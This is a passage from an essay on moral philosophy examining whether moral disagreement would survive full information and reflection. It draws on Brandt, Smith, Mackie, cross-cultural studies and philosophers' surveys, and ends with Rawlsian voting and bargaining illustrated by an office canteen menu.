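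This test counts more desires as irrational than Hume's does. The woman may already believe that most dogs are harmless, so she has no false belief to correct, but Brandt can still call her dislike irrational. However, no goal fails the test just because of its content. Rawls's grass counter could review every fact about lawns and still want to count the blades, and many of Street's ideally coherent eccentrics could likewise keep their own projects. Brandt accepted that people could complete the procedure and still want different things.

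The result may also depend on the order in which a person takes in the information. If Eric watches a film of salmon suffocating and then reads about a village that lives off its fish farm, he may dismiss the villagers' interests as an excuse. If he reads about the village first, he may sympathise with the farmers and find the film manipulative. The procedure could therefore give a weight of 0.5 in one case and 0.1 in the other, even though the man and the facts are the same.

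Brandt can reply that Eric should go over everything again until the order no longer matters. But some experiences can't be repeated in a different order. David Sobel considers someone trying to compare whole ways of life from the inside. If she already knows city life, she can't find out what it is like to grow up Amish without knowing any other life. We could imagine wiping her memory before each life and restoring all the memories at the end. But it is unclear why a person who suddenly remembered several lives would be a good judge of any of them.

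Another difficulty is that vivid information may change what people want without teaching them anything new. A woman who pictures her friends' digestive systems in detail whenever they eat together may stop wanting to have dinner with them. An honest official who keeps picturing everything a bribe would buy may start wanting to take one. It would be odd to conclude that the woman's wish for company or the official's honesty had been irrational.

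Brandt could insist on these conclusions, since he offered his definition as a replacement for the vague ordinary word "rational". But then the woman can ask why she should care whether her desires are rational in his sense. The procedure shows what would make a desire disappear. To show that losing it would be an improvement, Brandt would have to distinguish changes that correct a desire from other changes. That seems to require a view about which facts are reasons for wanting things.

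### Smith's prediction

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith describes a fully rational person as someone who has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. He accepts most of what Williams included in deliberation, such as using imagination, but adds that a rational person tries to make her desires systematic. If she wants many particular things, she looks for a more general desire that would explain and justify wanting them, and may give up desires that don't fit.

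Smith bases this on reflective equilibrium, a method Rawls made famous in *A Theory of Justice*. Fitzpatrick (2014) describes the method in *Moral Realism, Moral Disagreement, and Moral Psychology*. A person starts with moral judgements she is fairly confident of and didn't make out of anger or self-interest. She then looks for principles that would explain them. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, she revises one or the other, depending on which she is less committed to and which change would make her views more coherent. She should also compare rival sets of principles and try to fit her moral views together with her scientific and philosophical beliefs.

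Suppose Eric is sure that hurting a kitten for fun is wrong. He explains this by the principle that it is wrong to cause pain for a minor pleasure. If he believes that fish feel pain, the principle seems to imply that he shouldn't eat salmon for dinner. He could restrict the principle to mammals, but then he should look for a reason to draw the line there. If he can't find one, he may decide that fish pain matters more than he thought.

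Smith thinks that when we say there is a reason to do something, we imply that every fully rational person would want it done. His view therefore depends on his prediction that fully rational people would all come to want the same things. A single Caligula who knew everything, deliberated perfectly and still wanted to torture people would refute that prediction. It is hard to see why full rationality would change what he wants. His desire to cause as much suffering as possible can explain and justify all his smaller cruelties, so his desires are already more systematic than most people's. Making them more coherent might lead him to give up an occasional impulse of pity rather than his cruelty.

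### What ended slavery

Smith supports his prediction with history. According to Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence*, Smith argues that people once disagreed about slavery, democracy and the rights of workers and women as stubbornly as they now disagree about other questions, and that moral argument helped to end those disagreements. Smith infers that present disagreements could end in the same way. He thinks the best explanation for the earlier agreement is that people were gradually discovering moral truths. Michael Huemer makes a similar argument from the decline of slavery, torture, conquest and racial segregation. He stresses that opinion has moved in the same direction for centuries, in nearly every country.

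Hassan grants that people agree more than they used to, but objects that this supports Smith only if they changed their minds for good reasons. A speaker's eloquence or looks can win over an audience. People may also agree because they are afraid to stand out. In 1936 the psychologist Muzafer Sherif asked people in a dark room to describe the movements of a spot of light that only seemed to move. Their answers differed widely at first but became similar, though still wrong, once they had to give them in front of a group.

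Power can produce agreement too. From the seventh century, non-Muslims in Islamic states could avoid a special tax by converting. Between the eighth and twelfth centuries, Scandinavian nobles had political and financial reasons to become Christians. Later generations grew up with the new norms and sincerely accepted them. Few people would treat the resulting agreement as evidence for either religion.

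Huemer replies that separate causes like these could explain a worldwide trend only with a great deal of coincidence. Hassan answers that the same cause may have operated in many places. Shaun Nichols, for instance, suggests that norms are more likely to survive if they fit people's emotional reactions, and Friedrich Nietzsche thought that equality appealed to the weak because it protected them from the strong. Hassan concludes that the mere possibility of such explanations is enough to undermine Smith's argument. That conclusion seems hasty, because a possible explanation needn't be as good as Smith's. But Smith does need evidence about how people actually changed their minds, and the evidence from the history of slavery is mixed. Abolitionists argued against false beliefs about enslaved people and pointed out inconsistencies in their opponents' principles, but in the American South it took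 a war to end slavery.

Even if argument alone had turned people against slavery, this would be weak evidence about Caligula. The people whom abolitionists persuaded presumably already cared somewhat about suffering and fairness. Their change of mind shows how information and consistency can affect people who share those concerns, but Smith's prediction is about every possible rational agent.

### Mackie's argument from relativity

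Mackie took the history of morals as evidence against objective values. His argument from relativity, published in 1977, starts from the differences between the moral codes of different societies, periods and classes. He didn't think disagreement alone disproves moral facts, since scientists disagree too, but he thought scientists disagree because they have to speculate from inadequate evidence. He thought people's ways of life explain the differences between moral codes better than the idea that most societies perceive objective values very badly. For example, he suggested that people approve of monogamy because they live monogamously, rather than the reverse.

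Hassan contrasts moral disagreement with scientific disagreement. Two biologists who disagree about a hypothesis can usually agree on an experiment that would settle it. People who disagree about morality use thought experiments, analogies and appeals to sympathy, but they also disagree about how much these methods prove.

There could be moral facts even if Mackie's explanation is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy therefore notes that disagreement is direct evidence against realism only with a further premise, such as that people in favourable conditions would come to know any moral facts. Given that premise, disagreement in poor conditions is weak evidence against realism. Radical moral disagreement, which would persist even among people who were fully informed and reasoned well, would count against it. A realist could reply that nobody can ever know the moral facts, but few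 realists want to defend unknowable facts.

Most realists argue instead that little of the disagreement we see is radical. Some of it may be only apparent. Fitzpatrick suggests that societies that have allowed infanticide may accept the same principle as everyone else, that killing is permissible only in extreme circumstances, but have lived in harsher circumstances. Other disagreements depend on factual errors, prejudice or a failure to imagine other people's lives. Self-interest may explain why people disagree more about ethics than about chemistry. A slave owner, for example, has a lot to lose by admitting that slavery is wrong. Parfit argued in 1984 that it was too early to give up hope of agreement, because until recently few people had studied ethics without religious assumptions.

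These explanations are plausible for many disputes, but weaker for some. Self-interest can't easily explain why people disagree about imaginary cases in which they have no stake. Realists also have to say which influences count as distortions, and philosophers often disagree about this. If Eric cares more about fish after a visit to a farm upsets him, one philosopher may say that emotion has distorted his judgement and another that it has helped him see what matters. Until philosophers settle such questions, nobody can say with much confidence how much disagreement is radical.

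### Birds, insults and an innocent man

Brandt had looked for a radical disagreement long before he proposed cognitive psychotherapy. He studied the ethics of the Hopi, a Native American people in Arizona, by asking informants what they approved of and why, and published the results in 1954. In one of his examples, children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds soon died, and his informant said that nobody objected. Brandt considered whether the Hopi thought that birds felt no pain or would be rewarded after death, but he found no such belief. He concluded that the Hopi and white Americans differed in their basic attitudes to animals.

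If Brandt is right, the Hopi were like the version of Eric who accepts that fish feel pain and gives it little weight. But failing to find a factual belief doesn't prove there isn't one. Michele Moody-Adams has criticised the study, arguing that an outsider can easily misunderstand what an action means to the people who do it. Some Hopi may also have disapproved of the game but not thought it worth scolding children over.

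The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen compared white Southerners and Northerners in the United States. In their surveys, Southerners were more likely to call it "extremely justified" for a man to answer an insult with violence, and to think less of a man who didn't. Nisbett and Cohen also sent employers letters from an invented job applicant. In one version, the applicant had accidentally killed a man in a brawl who had boasted of sleeping with his fiancée. In the other, he had stolen a car when his family badly needed money. Southern employers were more sympathetic to the killer than to the thief, while Northern employers treated them alike.

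Researchers at the University of Michigan had a man bump into male students in a corridor and insult them. Levels of the stress hormone cortisol rose by 79 per cent in Southerners who were insulted and by 42 per cent in Southerners who weren't. The increases for Northerners were 33 and 39 per cent, respectively. Cohen and Nisbett trace the difference to settlers from herding regions such as parts of Scotland, where a reputation for violent revenge discouraged people from stealing a man's animals.

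John Doris and Alexandra Plakias treat the difference between Southerners and Northerners over violent responses to insults as a strong candidate for radical disagreement. The two groups seem to agree about what counts as an insult, neither seems less rational, and Southerners don't obviously benefit from being quick to fight. But the researchers' own explanation suggests that a factual belief might matter. If a Southerner thinks that a man who lets an insult pass will soon suffer something worse, he may regard violence as a kind of self-defence. Critics also question whether the surveys reveal a moral disagreement, because Southerners may be more willing to forgive violence without thinking it right.

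Doris and Plakias also cite an unpublished study by Kaiping Peng and colleagues that controls for factual beliefs more directly. American students of European descent and Chinese students read about a murder in a town with a history of ethnic violence. The authorities frame an innocent man because, unless they punish someone at once, there will be riots and many people will die. The Americans tended to say that the authorities had acted wrongly, and the Chinese students tended to say that they had acted rightly. Yet both groups answered factual questions similarly, including whether the innocent man would suffer and whether riots would cause suffering. Neither group had a personal stake in the outcome. The disagreement may still be about how to balance values that both groups accept. The Chinese students held the townspeople responsible for the man's punishment, which suggests that they thought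 he had been wronged.

### Whether anyone has reflected yet

Fitzpatrick thinks realists can accept these findings. Psychologists have found that people make most moral judgements quickly and without conscious reasoning. Many people, for example, condemn consensual incest between siblings but can't say why it is wrong. According to a theory that Stich developed with Chandra Sripada, children absorb the norms around them automatically, and these norms later produce strong reactions whose source people can't observe. If so, the students and the Southerners were reporting what they had absorbed. Such reactions are only the starting point for the method of reflective equilibrium. Fitzpatrick concludes that disagreement among people who haven't used the method doesn't show that it would fail to bring agreement.

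This is a good reply to anyone who treats the surveys as proof of radical disagreement. But it doesn't show that reflection *would* bring agreement, and there is some reason to doubt that it would. In reflective equilibrium, people resolve a conflict between a principle and a judgement by keeping whichever they are more committed to, so two people with different commitments could follow the method perfectly and move further apart. Stich, in *The Persistence of Moral Disagreement*, holds that his theory leaves plenty of room for moral reasoning but doesn't support the idea that reasoning leads to agreement. *The Argument From Moral Disagreement* (2023), a doctoral dissertation, adds a dilemma for Fitzpatrick's realist: reflective equilibrium probably wouldn't bring agreement, and if it did so only for idealised thinkers, that wouldn't show that people like us can know the moral facts.

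### Judging accidents in ten societies

The largest of these comparisons, to which Fitzpatrick and Stich both contributed, is *Small-scale societies exhibit fundamental variation in the role of intentions* (Barrett, Bolyanatz and colleagues, 2016). It reports interviews with 322 people in ten societies on six continents. Eight were small-scale societies of hunter-gatherers, herders or small farmers, and the others were Los Angeles and a rural Western community, Storozhnitsa. Each participant heard four stories about someone who hit another person, poisoned a well, took a bag or broke a food taboo. The character acted deliberately or by accident, or had a motive for or against the act. Participants rated on five-point scales how bad the act was, how much punishment it deserved and how it would affect the person's reputation.

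Across all ten societies, a deliberate or motivated act multiplied the odds of a judgement one point more severe by about 5. The effect varied a good deal between stories:

| Story | How much intention multiplied the odds of a harsher judgement |
|---|---|
| Theft | 20 |
| Poisoning a well | 7 |
| Breaking a food taboo | 1.5 (not quite statistically significant) |

It also varied between societies. It was largest in Los Angeles and Storozhnitsa, and was not significant overall among the Himba of Namibia or on the Fijian island of Yasawa. Nearly everywhere, participants judged a man who hit someone much less harshly if he had acted in self-defence or to reach a bucket of water during a fire. Insanity greatly reduced blame in Los Angeles but did not reduce it on Yasawa.

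Barrett and colleagues asked participants how intentional each act was and how it affected the victim. The answers help to detect simple misunderstandings, but other factual beliefs could still explain some of the variation. Some Pacific societies reportedly discourage speculation about other people's reasons. Someone who thinks nobody can know whether a poisoning was an accident may judge it by its results, but still agree that intention would matter if we could know it.

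Astuti and Bloch (2015), in *The causal cognition of wrong doing*, describe a clearer case from Madagascar. People there expect incest to bring catastrophe on the whole community, even if the couple didn't know they were related, and they hold everyone responsible for repairing the damage. Astuti and Bloch found that people there understand very well how intention affects blame, including in cases of incest, though at first they seem not to care about it. Anyone who expected a catastrophe would want to prevent it, whoever was to blame.

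It is harder to think of a factual belief that would make accidentally poisoning a well as bad as doing it deliberately. Barrett and colleagues mention that some groups hold a whole family responsible for what one member does, which looks more like a difference in values. But they acknowledge that they didn't design their study to test explanations. Their results are good evidence that moral judgements vary, but don't establish that the variation would survive full information and reflection.

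In one story used by Barrett and colleagues, the attacker sincerely believed that it was praiseworthy to hit a weak person to toughen him up, though his community disagreed. None of the societies studied treated this belief as an excuse. Barrett and colleagues suggest that people nearly everywhere may think at least some moral questions have answers that don't depend on what a person believes. This is evidence about how people think about morality, and they could all be mistaken.

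### How far philosophers agree

Brian Leiter thinks disagreements among philosophers are better evidence, because philosophers know one another's arguments and have spent years reflecting on them. Work by Boespflug (2025), cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, suggests that philosophers agree more than their reputation implies. The results of its two surveys are on the website *ethics data*. In the first, 364 people with graduate degrees in philosophy responded to invitations on philosophy websites, and 92 per cent of them claimed some expertise in ethics. People who answer such invitations may be untypical, so the second survey drew on 28 randomly chosen American universities and colleges, where 48 of the 136 ethicists invited took part.

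Of those with an opinion in the first survey, 91 per cent thought abortion should be legal in the first three months of pregnancy, but only 51 per cent thought so about the last three. Among specialists on punishment, 85 per cent opposed the death penalty. Everyone in the second survey agreed that slavery is immoral. But participants were almost evenly divided about which general theory of ethics is correct. Liberals outnumbered conservatives by about ten to one, so some of the agreement may come from shared politics.

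Factual beliefs could explain some of the remaining disagreement. Most participants condemned eating meat from factory farms, but they gave very different answers about humanely raised animals. Philosophers who disagree about a particular farm may therefore disagree only about how it treats its animals. The division over general theories is harder to explain this way, because a utilitarian and a Kantian can agree about every consequence of framing an innocent man and still disagree about whether it is wrong.

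In the 2020 PhilPapers survey of nearly 2,000 philosophers, 62 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism and 26 per cent rejected it or leaned against it, according to Carini's *Most Philosophers Believe in Objective Morality*. They were more evenly split on eating animals, with about 48 per cent saying that eating meat is permissible and about 45 per cent favouring a vegetarian or vegan diet. Realists can reply that even philosophers haven't finished reflecting, and a survey can't refute that. But the longer careful people disagree while knowing the same facts and arguments, the less reason there is to expect more reflection to bring them together.

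### Deciding what to do without agreeing

Someone has to choose next week's menu for Jane and Eric's office canteen while moral philosophers still disagree. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), Rawls asked how people who disagree about fundamental questions can live together on fair terms. He accepted that prejudice, selfishness and stubbornness cause many disagreements, but thought that conscientious people would still disagree because of what he called the burdens of judgement. Evidence is often complicated and conflicting. People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently, as Jane and Eric do. Many concepts are vague, so people have to use their judgement in hard cases. Their judgement depends partly on their life experience, which varies greatly in a modern society. There are often serious considerations of different kinds on both sides, and no society has room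 for every value, so people must give up some things they care about.

Someone who recognises these burdens can think that Eric is wrong without thinking that he is unreasonable. Rawls concluded from this that it is unreasonable for citizens to use state power to impose a religion or a philosophy of life on people who could reasonably reject it. His argument doesn't imply that there is no truth about such matters, or that every view is reasonable. By a reasonable person he meant someone willing to propose fair terms of cooperation and to keep them if others do, so Caligula would not count as reasonable.

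One fair way to decide about the menu is to vote. Suppose the canteen can serve farmed salmon, salmon grown from cells in a laboratory, or lentils, and the staff fall into three groups of equal size:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salmon lovers | Farmed salmon | Laboratory salmon | Lentils |
| People worried about fish | Laboratory salmon | Lentils | Farmed salmon |
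| People who distrust laboratory food | Lentils | Farmed salmon | Laboratory salmon |

Two thirds of the staff prefer farmed salmon to laboratory salmon, two thirds prefer laboratory salmon to lentils, and two thirds prefer lentils to farmed salmon. Each person's preferences are transitive, but the majority's form a cycle. The French mathematician Condorcet noticed in the eighteenth century that this could happen. If the staff first vote between two of the options and then between the winner and the third, the third always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the menu. The staff may still have good reason to accept the result if they agreed on the order beforehand, but the result doesn't show what they ought to eat.

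A vote can sometimes be evidence about who is right. Condorcet also proved that if voters judge independently and are each more likely than not to answer a yes-or-no question correctly, the majority is even more likely to be correct. With 101 independent voters, the majority is right about 84 per cent of the time if each voter has a 55 per cent chance of being right, but only about 16 per cent of the time if each has a 45 per cent chance. To treat a vote on a moral question as evidence, Jane would need to know that her colleagues were better than chance at such questions, and she can no more check this than she could check Eric's record.

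Jane and Eric could also bargain. Suppose Eric mainly wants salmon on Fridays, and Jane mainly wants the canteen to stop buying from a farm that lets its fish suffocate. They could agree that the canteen would serve salmon only on Fridays, and only from a farm that stuns fish before killing them. Because their priorities differ, both would get what they care about most without changing their minds about how much fish pain matters. If Jane thought serving any fish was as bad as murder, she would probably refuse.

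As with Carla and Dan's fishing agreement, the terms also depend on what happens if Jane and Eric don't agree. If the canteen will keep serving farmed salmon every day without an agreement, Eric can hold out for more than Fridays. The fish can't vote or bargain, so their interests count only as far as people like Jane take them into account. If she loses the vote or has to accept a poor bargain, she can keep to the result while still trying to persuade Eric that it is wrong.
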